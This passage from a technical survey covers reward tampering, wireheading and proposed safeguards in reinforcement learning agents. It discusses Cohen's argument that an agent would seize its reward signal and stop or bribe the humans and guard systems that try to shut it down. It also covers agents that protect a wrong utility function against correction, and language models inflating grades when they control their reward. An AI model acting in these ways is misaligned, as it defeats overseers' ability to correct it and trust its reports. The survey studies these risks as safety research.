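| Q-learning, a standard algorithm | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with softmax exploration | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Uniform choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goals, the quantilisers came close to the calculated values. With one goal they performed worse than calculated, and much worse at the two higher thresholds. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so the agents should have performed equally well at each, and something in the implementation must have caused the difference. Individual runs also varied widely around the averages, because a quantiliser that picks the corrupt tile stays there for the rest of the run.

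The guarantee is much weaker when an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place. An agent that gets a reward of 1 once per ten-step lap and nothing in between averages 0.1 per step, so the threshold for that cycle can't exceed 0.1. Everitt and colleagues describe a general version of the agent that samples rewarding states and follows a policy that collects reward from them. They call it unsuitable for practical use because it must first evaluate every stationary policy.

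Choosing the threshold is also difficult. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that making a quantiliser more selective may appear to improve its performance until it suddenly fails. The paper also warns that a quantiliser has no particular reason to build successors that quantilise.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes an agent that chooses from the best actions a person might take. Suppose it selects the best one in a trillion of these actions, but its model of the person assigns a one-in-a-million probability to plans no person would follow, because it can't rule them out. The agent can then easily select those plans, so it is in effect maximising again.

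### Why an advanced agent might test its reward signal

Everitt and colleagues' Bayesian agent starts with the true reward as its goal, whereas the agent in the 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues has to infer its goal from the rewards it receives. In the interview, Cohen explains the argument using an imaginary box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward.

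Two models explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The reward is the number on the box in the distal model and the number the camera records in the proximal model. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No observation can refute the proximal model in the same way, because the agent only receives what reaches the camera.

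Cohen's conclusion rests on six premises:

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises when information is worth its cost.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs little.
5. Some available course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward, and it can find one.
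6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

The third and fourth premises depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work yields 0.6 per step and a test takes five steps, during which the agent gets no reward. If the proximal model is right, the agent needs ten more unrewarded steps to seize the signal and then gets 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above 10%, and at γ = 0.999, above 0.8%. At γ = 0.9 it is never worthwhile, because seizing the signal would yield less discounted reward than honest work even if the proximal model were right. An agent that gave the proximal model a one-in-a-billion chance would need an effective horizon of more than 7 billion steps for the test to be worthwhile.

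Cohen accepts that some agents don't meet the premises. For a chess program, "I am rewarded for winning" is so much simpler than a model that includes a computer and its operators that the program would never test the difference. An interviewer suggested training the agent on examples of paper in front of the camera, marked as false rewards. Cohen replied that the proximal model could become "the number the camera sees, unless someone has marked it as false". Such training makes the proximal model more complicated, but Cohen considers it an open question whether enough training would sufficiently bias the agent against that model.

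Another objection is that training selects behaviour that earns reward without making the agent want reward. The usual comparison is human evolution, which selected for having offspring, though few people try to have as many as possible. Cohen answers that an agent in unfamiliar situations, such as a series of new video games, has to treat some observation as evidence of what counts as success, and it can then interfere with that observation. Cohen also expects learning algorithms to correct a policy much faster than evolution does, partly by training on imagined situations. The first argument is strongest for agents that must discover new goals while they work, which a system trained for one narrow task may never need to do.

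The interviewers also questioned whether the agent would have to take over the world, since it could just overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down, so it would have to stop them too. The interviewers then suggested using other advanced systems as guards. Cohen expects that a more capable agent would offer the guards maximum reward forever, and that they would have no reason to refuse. But this assumes the guards also maximise long-term reward. A guard that imitates people or counts only the next few rewards might refuse.

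Cohen and colleagues argue in The Decoder that the agent would never stop trying to make its reward safer, and would therefore compete with people for energy. But discounting limits how much reward it would give up for extra safety. Even at γ = 0.99, reducing the chance of losing all future reward from one in a million to one in ten million is worth only 0.00009.

### A sealed room and a short episode

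*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent for which the fifth premise should fail. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can only display text, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all remaining steps get a reward of 0.

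BoMAI maximises only the total reward of the current episode, though it may learn from all earlier episodes. It can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then that episode's rewards are fixed, so power outside the room is useless to it.

The room wouldn't be enough without the short horizon. If BoMAI also counted rewards from later episodes, it could gain by persuading the operator to do something outside. An ordinary discount factor doesn't give the same protection. At γ = 0.99, more than a third of the value of a constant reward comes after the first 100 steps. A timer alone would also be unreliable. Cohen points out in the interview that an agent that counts rewards until a timer goes off has a reason to break the timer.

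BoMAI explores by sometimes letting a human mentor choose all the actions in an episode, and it does this with higher probability when it expects to learn more. Its initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much it can learn, so the mentor's share of episodes falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, provided its hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy.

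The physical setup alone doesn't make BoMAI safe, because BoMAI could have a false model of its reward. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, this model fits the data as well as the correct one, but it could lead BoMAI to try to trick the operator into having someone alter the cell later.

Cohen and colleagues therefore give less initial weight to models that need more memory during an episode. A model with ℓ memory cells gets a weight proportional to βˡ, so at β = 0.5, 20 extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a million. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which BoMAI's actions affect its current reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true model. Given this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches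 0. As evidence, they report that memory use grew with the size of the environment among better-than-median programs on a public leaderboard. This supports the general idea that larger environments require more memory, but not the specific assumption about BoMAI's models.

The design has several costs:

- People benefit only from what the operator can understand and pass on.
- BoMAI is rewarded for convincing answers, which need not be correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this safe enough to fix by trial and error, for example by asking for the best objections to an answer in the next episode.
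- BoMAI loses reward if the operator leaves early, so it has a reason to keep the operator in the room even in a medical emergency.
- It might threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing outside afterwards.
- It is far too demanding to run, because it has to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

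The safety theorem also applies only in the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally, without proving this order, that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The mentor could teach it about the door by opening it early in some episodes.

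## Agents that judge plans by their present reward function or a learned utility

BoMAI's safety depends on a sealed room and a short episode. Other designs change how the agent compares plans, rather than its surroundings or horizon. The agent predicts what each plan would do to the world, then scores the predicted world with its current reward function, not with the reward signal it would receive later.

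Take the earlier agent that earns 0.9 per step from its task and needs ten steps to take over its reward signal. Suppose the task is sorting parcels, and the agent takes over the signal by rewriting its reward program to return 1 for every state. With γ = 0.99, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Scored by the future signal | Scored by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sorting | 90.0 | 90.0 |
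| Rewrite the program, then idle | 90.4 | 0 |
| Rewrite the program, then go on sorting | 90.4 | 81.4 |

A reward maximiser rewrites the program, but an agent that judges plans by its present reward function does not, because that function gives no reward for unsorted parcels, whatever the rewritten program would return. Even if the agent expected to go on sorting afterwards, it would lose ten steps of work by rewriting the program.

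### Utility over a model of the world

Much of this literature replaces the reward with a utility function, which the agent computes for itself. Hibbard has the agent do this in two steps. From its history h of actions and observations, it infers the most probable model q of its environment, with a preference for short programs. It then applies the utility function to the hidden states of that model:

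u(h) = Σ P(z|h,q) u_q(h,z)

Here z is one possible history of hidden states, so the agent averages over what may really have happened.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a bit that may change at random once every four steps. The agent sees the bit and scores 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. It can be sure of three values in four and has to guess the fourth, so it averages 0.875. It also has a delusion box that can make its sensor show any value. An agent that scored the displayed bit would make the display match its last prediction and get 1 every time. Hibbard's agent instead scores the bit in its model of the environment. It leaves the box off because, with the box on, it could no longer see the real bit and its predictions would be no better than chance, averaging 0.5.

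The agent avoids the box because it needs information. In a deterministic world that it has already modelled accurately, it would neither gain nor lose anything by blinding itself. Hibbard supports the approach with two examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes writing the function, for example "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", using descriptions that the agent later matches to parts of the model. The agent first trains with a separate utility function that rewards learning about the world. If nothing in the finished model matches the description, the agent fails or has to keep learning.

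The main objection is that the agent's model may be wrong. In a later note, Hibbard argues that inaccurate models cause failures much simpler than wireheading. His example is an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while drying its hair. But an agent that searches through many plans may favour the ones its model overrates, so even rare errors can matter.

In another approach, the agent also learns the utility function. LessWrong's *Value learning* traces this idea to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 proposed an agent that considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its probability given the evidence. If the agent is 70% sure that people want parcels sorted by size and 30% sure that they want them sorted by destination, it scores each plan by both standards and takes the weighted average.

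Having the agent learn its utility function spares the designer from writing it, but can give the agent a reason to steer its learning towards a function that is easy to satisfy. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when some kinds of agent have this problem and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent with a good utility function might still replace it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose every action combines something they do in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function they will use from the next step on. The paper compares three ways of valuing such actions.

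| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy the agent expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either the present or the future one | Makes its utility function return 1 for everything |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

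In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it set its own utility function to 1 for every position by typing a certain command. The hedonistic agent types the command, since no plan can be worth more than a constant utility of 1. The ignorant agent assumes that it would play just as well afterwards, so it is indifferent to typing the command. The realistic agent predicts that its later self would value every position equally and would play worse. Worse play has lower utility under its present function, so it doesn't type the command.

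The proof for the realistic agent considers a successor policy that, after some observation, would act worse than the present one by the original utility function. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so choosing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the present policy. An optimal agent therefore never chooses it, and the same argument applies to each later successor. Hibbard had proved a similar result for agents that change themselves only when the change is a strict improvement. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

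The theorem assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depends on the modifications. Designers therefore don't have to penalise self-modification, and such a penalty could also discourage useful changes such as faster code. But the theorem covers only changes to the agent, so it doesn't rule out the chess player altering the chess program to report wins.

A commenter on Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* proposed a game that distinguishes the ignorant agent from the realistic one. The agent twice chooses to send A or B. At first AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1, but between the two choices a program swaps the values of AA and AB in the agent's memory.

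- An ignorant agent plans AA and sends A. After the swap it prefers AB, so it sends B and gets −1 by its original values.
- A realistic agent foresees that it will send B the second time. It therefore sends B the first time too and gets 1.

In the post itself, Heinisch had favoured an agent that adds up the utility it will experience at each step, measured by the utility function it will have at that step. Such an agent sometimes accepts the "Simpleton Gambit", in which it gets maximum utility forever in exchange for becoming a program that always repeats the same action. An agent refuses the gambit if it foresees how its goals would change but judges the change by its present goals.

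### Protecting the wrong goal

The realistic agent protects its utility function whether or not the function is right. Suppose the parcel robot's designers discover that its function rewards moving parcels instead of sorting them, and they want to correct it. The robot's present function assigns 0.9 per step to its current behaviour and only 0.2 to the corrected behaviour. At γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are 90 and 20, so the robot would go up to 149 steps without reward to prevent the correction.

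Everitt and colleagues point out that if the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent will have an incentive to stop learning. They add that an agent that explores by sometimes acting at random may remove this exploration, since random actions usually lower expected utility.

The theorem also requires perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. In the worst case, its loss after t steps of possible self-modification, measured from that time onwards, is about

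min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

A flaw that causes a loss L after t−1 steps lowers the value of today's choice by γ^(t−1)L. An agent that tolerates an error of ε in that value may therefore overlook any L up to ε/γ^(t−1). If ε is 1% of the maximum value, the agent may overlook a total loss after 45 steps at γ = 0.9 and after 460 steps at γ = 0.99. An agent with a higher γ is safer here because it gives later losses more weight.

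Tětek and colleagues found no exponential growth in loss for agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, utilities or discount factors. In the worst case, these agents lose no more than similar agents that cannot modify themselves. The exponential loss is also a worst case, so an actual agent may do much better. The model leaves out human correction, which could catch a flaw before it grew.

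### Causal influence diagrams

In their later analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find which parts of the reward process an agent has a reason to influence. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for all other variables. A solid arrow means one variable can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

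An agent can have a reason to influence a variable X only if the diagram has a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions through X to a reward. If every path from X to a reward passes through a later decision of the agent, its only possible reason to influence X is to make X more informative. A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

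The diagrams show the two kinds of tampering as different paths:

- Function tampering: action → reward function → reward
- Input tampering: action → link between the world and the observation → observation → reward

In the running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its observed reward is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the area)

The designer wants diamonds, so the parameters θ_diamond and θ_rock should be 1 and −1, but the initial reward function favours rocks. If the agent passes a tile where the user stands, the user corrects both parameters. The agent can also change them by stepping on two other tiles. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both parameters to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

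### Two forms of current-reward-function optimisation

Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with an early solution, which they call current-reward-function optimisation. At step k, the agent maximises Σ R(S_t; θ_k), which keeps the reward function fixed as it is at step k, instead of Σ R(S_t; θ_t), in which the reward function may change.

If the user does change the function, the agent changes its plans. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and later push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of dealing with this time-inconsistency (TI):

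- A TI-considering agent foresees that a new reward function would change its later behaviour. It therefore tries to keep the present function, like the realistic agent. In the example, it avoids the user and collects rocks.
- A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would follow its present function forever. It has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles that change the numbers. The user corrects its reward function, and it collects diamonds as intended.

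In the parcel example, a TI-considering agent expects to idle after rewriting its program, so it scores that plan at 0. A TI-ignoring agent expects to go on sorting and scores it at 81.4. If rewriting took no time, the TI-ignoring agent's score would be 90, the same as for leaving the program alone. This agent therefore lets people correct it but doesn't protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues recommend choosing between the two types according to whether correction or protection matters more. They suggest that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring and that some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm, may be TI-considering.

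Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. If other people can read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For TI-considering agents, the reward function must also reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction.

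A TI-ignoring agent doesn't plan for corrections. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that do. In both, the agent learns a reward function whose expected content it cannot influence.

A direct learner treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the example, it goes straight to the user to find out what to collect. Its remaining incentive is to get more information, which could lead it to interrogate the user by force. The designer also has to specify how feedback relates to the intended function. If that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

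The other design uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and waiting there. The agent can learn from experience how users update reward functions, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

### Remedies for false inputs

Keeping the reward function intact doesn't help if the agent can falsify its input. In a second version of the grid, the agent and the reward function receive a view of only four tiles near the agent. The agent can add false diamonds to this view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward if it covers all four tiles with false diamonds and then walks to the goal area.

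One remedy is to base rewards on the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy will prevent input tampering. In the example, it would give reward only if the agent goes up, then right, then stops. But a designer able to write such a function could usually program the policy directly. A useful function would have to detect success in histories that nobody had planned.

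The other remedy follows Hibbard and bases rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture over its lens still knows where the diamonds are, so the picture earns it no reward. But this works only if the reward function matches how the agent encodes its beliefs. If the agent stores 90% confidence in state 1 and 10% in state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version of its model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour.

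Designers must therefore choose again whether the agent considers or ignores such changes. A TI-considering agent has a reason to preserve its model, possibly against useful updates. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence the model, but it may still end up in belief states to which the reward function assigns the wrong reward. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done, because the agent's beliefs contain only what it can infer from them.

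### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) returns to Dewey's idea and tries to prevent the agent from steering its own learning. A person with an unknown utility function u* looks at the state s and sends a reward u*(s). The agent's sensors may distort this reward, and the agent uses the reward it observes as evidence about u*.

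The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B(s|a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r|s) is the probability of observing reward r there.
- C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. It implies a probability C(r|s) that the true utility of s is r.

The value of an action is the expected utility of the resulting state, judged by what the agent will believe after it has seen the reward:

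V(a) = Σ B(s|a) B(r|s) C(u|s,r) u(s)

Without a further rule, this equals the expected observed reward, so the agent wireheads like any reward maximiser. Everitt and Hutter therefore permit an action only if B(r|s) = C(r|s) for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to, meaning that the rewards the agent expects to observe match those it expects to be true. The rule forbids the agent from setting its sensor to 1, because it would be certain to observe 1 but not certain that 1 is the state's true reward.

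The rule also prevents the agent from choosing an action because it expects the action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. By Bayes' theorem, C(u|s,r) = C(u) C(r|s,u)/C(r|s). If B(r|s) equals C(r|s), the two cancel, and

Σ B(r|s) C(u|s,r) = Σ C(u) C(r|s,u) = C(u)

where the sums run over the rewards r. On average, the agent's beliefs after the reward equal its beliefs before. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually sees, just as looking into a fridge can tell you whether there is milk, although deciding to look cannot. The main theorem follows by substitution:

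V(a) = Σ B(s|a) C(u) u(s)

The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent has no incentive to falsify it.

In one example, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to one under which it is worth 1. Without the rule, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to show a reward of 1. That reward is possible only under the second function, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and values the plan at 1. With the rule, the agent values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and prefers the neutral position.

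Everitt and Hutter say that the rule would also permit a sensor stuck at 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. By their own definition, this is true in the neutral position but not after a loss, when swapping would make the agent expect a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 even though it assigns a probability of only 1/3 to a true utility of 1. The error doesn't affect the theorem. But if both utility functions were equally likely, the swap would satisfy the rule, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth, as in the world with an inverted signal. Everitt and Hutter rely on the assumption that an agent with no incentive to distort its sensors won't do so.

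They also tested the design in a small program with five basic states, each with four possible sensors: accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The agent could go to any of the 20 combinations. A reward maximiser always chose the sensor stuck at 3. The new agent formed its beliefs about ten possible utility functions from two states known to have accurate sensors, then chose only permitted actions. Under most settings, all of these led to states with accurate sensors.

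The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter do not settle whether it holds for longer sequences, which are the only setting where reward cycles arise. The designer also has to supply a set of utility functions and starting beliefs that satisfy the rule wherever the sensors are accurate. If the true utility function isn't in the set, the agent cannot learn it.

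### Checking each experience before learning from it

A trained neural network has no explicit utility function that it could apply to a proposed change in itself. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (June 2026) uses the agent's learned reward model and value estimates instead. The method, MCVL, treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent:

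1. The agent acts and records the state, its action, the reward and the next state.
2. If the reward is close to what its reward model predicted, it adds the record to its training data.
3. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains them for the same number of updates, one with the new record and one without.
4. It simulates both copies from the same starting states and scores them with its present reward model, plus its present value estimate for whatever comes after the simulation.
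5. If the copy trained with the record scores at least as high, the agent keeps the record. Otherwise, it discards the record and restarts the episode.

The standard gridworld settings use 5,000 updates per copy and 20 simulations of 30 steps. A single update doesn't work, because it barely changes the policy. By the time the policy does change, the value estimates already favour the exploit.

The agent first needs examples without reward hacking. In four gridworlds, these came from a version of the world without the exploit. In three simulated robot tasks, random behaviour was enough because it rarely triggers the exploit.

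The researchers compared MCVL with the ordinary algorithms, an "Oracle" trained on the true reward, and an agent that stopped learning after the initial examples. Over ten runs per task, MCVL performed about as well as the Oracle on all seven tasks, while the ordinary algorithms exploited the reward. The researchers also tested a simpler agent that froze its reward model after the initial training but kept learning from every experience, with no check.

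| Task | Exploit | Simpler agent without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A button pays 5, but pressing it repeatedly means moving the box the wrong way | Matched the Oracle |
| Absent Supervisor | A shortcut costs reward only when a supervisor is present | Far below the Oracle |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes all tomatoes look watered | True performance fell |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes each rock pay 10 | Matched the Oracle |
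| Reacher | Holding the arm in one small region pays 50 | Matched the Oracle |
| Ant | Hard impacts at speed pay a bonus | Matched the Oracle |
| HalfCheetah | Running with a low front end pays a bonus | Matched the Oracle |

Judging by a reward model from before the exploit was therefore enough in five tasks, and the elaborate check added little. The clearest evidence for the check comes from Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten simpler agents did worse than the worst Oracle run. The comparison in Tomato Watering is unfair because the researchers gave MCVL a simulator that tracks the real tomatoes, which is the accurate world model that Hibbard's agent would have to learn. Without the simulator, MCVL did not prevent the exploit.

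MCVL also did better than one would expect from the common alternative of penalising an agent for departing from a known safe policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, the researchers found no penalty strength, in any of ten runs, at which the intended policy would rank above both the safe policy and the exploit. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable strength existed in all ten runs for one type of policy and in about half for another.

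The paper's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the scores. If each copy's score is within ε of its true return, learning from an accepted record lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. With γ = 0.95 and 30 simulated steps, errors of 0.01 in the reward model and 0.1 in the value estimates give 2ε ≈ 0.36. The bound applies to one record at a time, so losses could add up over thousands of records.

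The check failed in several situations:

- Without the initial examples, MCVL exploited the reward like the ordinary algorithm. In Box Moving, all runs avoided the exploit after 300 steps of initial training.
- When the number of supervisors rose from one to ten, detection became less reliable, although the change was purely visual.
- With short simulations, an exploit that paid immediately could score higher than a good policy that first had to cross an area with low rewards.
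- In Rocks and Diamonds, comparisons that began after a rock was already in the goal area were useless, because neither copy could remove it. The researchers had to start the simulations from the beginning of the episode.

Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual on the robot tasks.

None of these designs removes a loop that already earns reward under the present reward function. In the earlier choice between a loop and a final goal, an agent that judges by its present function also loops at γ = 0.999, because neither plan changes the function. The MCVL paper acknowledges this limit for the boat race. If the reward model has learned that target hits are rewarded, it predicts the reward correctly, and the agent keeps the record without checking it. The paper recommends better reward design as a complement, including potential-based shaping, although shaping alone would not remove the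 boat's loop.

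## Whether trained agents pursue the reward signal

The theorems about tampering assume an agent that compares all its options and takes the one with the highest discounted reward. Training only makes some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely, and a trained agent might not pursue reward at all.

### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" argues that trained agents normally don't pursue the reward signal. In most deep reinforcement learning, the reward is a multiplier in the update rule. If an action earns more than expected, the update strengthens whatever computation in the network led to that action. The network doesn't need to represent reward for this to work.

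*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a passage with one of Turner's examples, a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds near the centre of its view. Reward for tidying could strengthen many small patterns like this. The resulting robot would tidy, but its designers would have no reason to expect it to pursue the reward itself. Turner expected that capable agents might care somewhat about reward, but not as their main aim.

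The argument depends largely on exploration. The Bellman equation takes the maximum over every available action, tried or untried, so the best policy tampers with the reward signal whenever tampering is worth the most. But an update can strengthen only actions the agent has taken, so an agent that has never tampered doesn't learn to. In the two-state world, the same limitation kept a learning agent from finding out that crossing was worth 18.

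A small calculation shows how strong the protection is. An agent chooses between working, which gives a reward of 0.9, and tampering, which gives 1. It turns two scores into probabilities, and each update moves the scores in the direction that raises average reward, with a step size of 1. If p is the probability of tampering, one update raises p by about

0.2 p²(1−p)²

The square makes growth very slow when p is small, because the agent rarely tries the action and because a change in the action's score barely changes a tiny probability. Tampering becomes as likely as working after about 540 updates if p starts at 1%, and after about 5 million if p starts at one in a million. These figures assume averaged updates. If p is one in a million, an agent that learns from single attempts has only about a 10% chance of tampering even once in 100,000 actions.

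The protection ends quickly once tampering has been rewarded a few times. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which later learning favours a high-reward action the agent has already found. Trying an exploit doesn't always make it a habit, though. Metoyer's agents pressed the reset often but didn't settle into pressing it.

Turner also argued that an agent with some foresight might deliberately avoid tampering. A robot that cares about tidying can predict that pressing its own reward button would train it to press the button instead of picking up trash. It therefore has the same reason to avoid the button as the realistic agent that protects its utility function.

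### Replies to Turner

The argument is strongest for a network that maps observations directly to actions. Some agents instead learn to predict reward and then search for plans with high predicted reward. These agents are designed to pursue reward, and they can find a plan to tamper with it by searching their model of the world, even if they have never tampered before. Aslanides's planner headed for the tile that inflated its rewards as soon as the tile was within range.

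Another reply is that an agent may not have to try tampering during training to learn to seek reward. Reasoning about the grader, the program or model that scores its answers, can earn a language model more reward on ordinary tasks, so training can strengthen this reasoning without any tampering. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model which correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets as much reward as one that shares its developers' goals. Training therefore does not penalise the first model, and gives it more reward where the grader is wrong. If an opportunity to tamper appeared later, such a model might take it the first time.

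Cohen's answer to the comparison with human evolution also suggests that trained agents would pursue reward, since an agent in an unfamiliar task has to look for some sign of what counts as success. But "reward" may be too narrow a term for what such an agent would pursue. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least about as plausible as wanting reward, and that they carry different risks.

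Both sides expect rewarded behaviour to become more common, so observing this alone doesn't show which side is right. They disagree about what an agent does when it learns that the grader now rewards something else. A robot with tidying habits would go on tidying, at least until further training changed the habits, while a reward-seeking robot would switch at once.

### The drug in the Snake game

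In a 2004 model of addiction by the neuroscientist David Redish, a drug produces a surge in the brain's prediction error that learning can never cancel, so the value of taking the drug keeps rising. In an early experiment, *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) adapted this model to the video game Snake, where a player steers a snake that grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself.

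Their version had two kinds of food. A seed gave a reward of 20 and lengthened the snake by one cell. A "drug" gave k times as much and lengthened the snake by u cells, which makes the rest of the game harder. Behzadan and colleagues call the agent addicted if eating the drug leads to a worse position than the alternative but still has the higher value. They derived two conditions for a board of n × n cells and a snake with a starting length of L₀:

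- (k−1)/γ > n² − L₀, so that the drug's immediate reward outweighs all the seeds the agent could still eat.
- k < u, so that an agent which ate only drugs would run out of room with a lower total than one which ate only seeds.

On the 8 × 8 board, with a starting length of 4 and γ = 0.9, the first condition requires k to be above 55. The second condition would then require one drug to lengthen the snake by at least 56 cells, to 60 of the board's 64.

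The experiments did not come close to meeting this condition. Behzadan and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in three settings, one with a worthless drug, one with k = 1.5 and u = 4, and one with k = 6 and u = 8. They say the last setting satisfies both conditions, but (6−1)/0.9 is about 5.6, and the condition requires more than 60.

The first condition is much stricter than necessary because it counts all future seeds at full value. Suppose the agent needs five steps to reach each seed. At γ = 0.9, all the seeds after the present one are together worth only 1.44 times as much as the present one, so a drug with k above 2.44 beats an adjacent seed even if it ends the game. In the third experiment, preferring the drug may therefore have been the best policy under the agent's discounted reward, and it looks like addiction only to someone who adds up the score without discounting.

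Agents in both drug settings ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference wasn't significant. They ate similar amounts in both settings, although the drug gave four times as much reward in the second. Agents with the worthless drug scored much higher. Those with rewarded drugs stopped improving early, which Behzadan and colleagues attribute to a local optimum that more exploration might help them escape.

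The study provides little evidence about whether agents aim for reward itself. The drug was an ordinary reward that Q-learning could learn to predict, whereas the drug in Redish's model causes a surge that learning cannot cancel. Eating it didn't interfere with the reward signal, so it wasn't wireheading in the sense used for the delusion box. The agent also couldn't have repeated it forever, because each drug used up space on the board. The experiment is, however, consistent with the earlier result that a low γ favours a near reward over a longer series of later ones.

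### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting gave language models direct control of the reward signal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds. In each one, the model produced an answer and received one reward, and the algorithm made the model's output more likely if that reward was above a running average.

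| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score; the grade has no effect |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On summaries, grade inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest one. Control of the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation in the Selfgrade condition, and the other 0.55 occurred without it.

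Part of that 0.55 may come from the scale used for the external score. Summaries were scored with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can share few of them. On reviews and arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong, inflation was close to zero or negative in the Honest condition, though it reached about 0.20 on reviews in the Selfgrade condition. Africa and Ting suggest instead that a model stops attempting a vague task sooner because the expected return from honest work is lower, but they did not test this.

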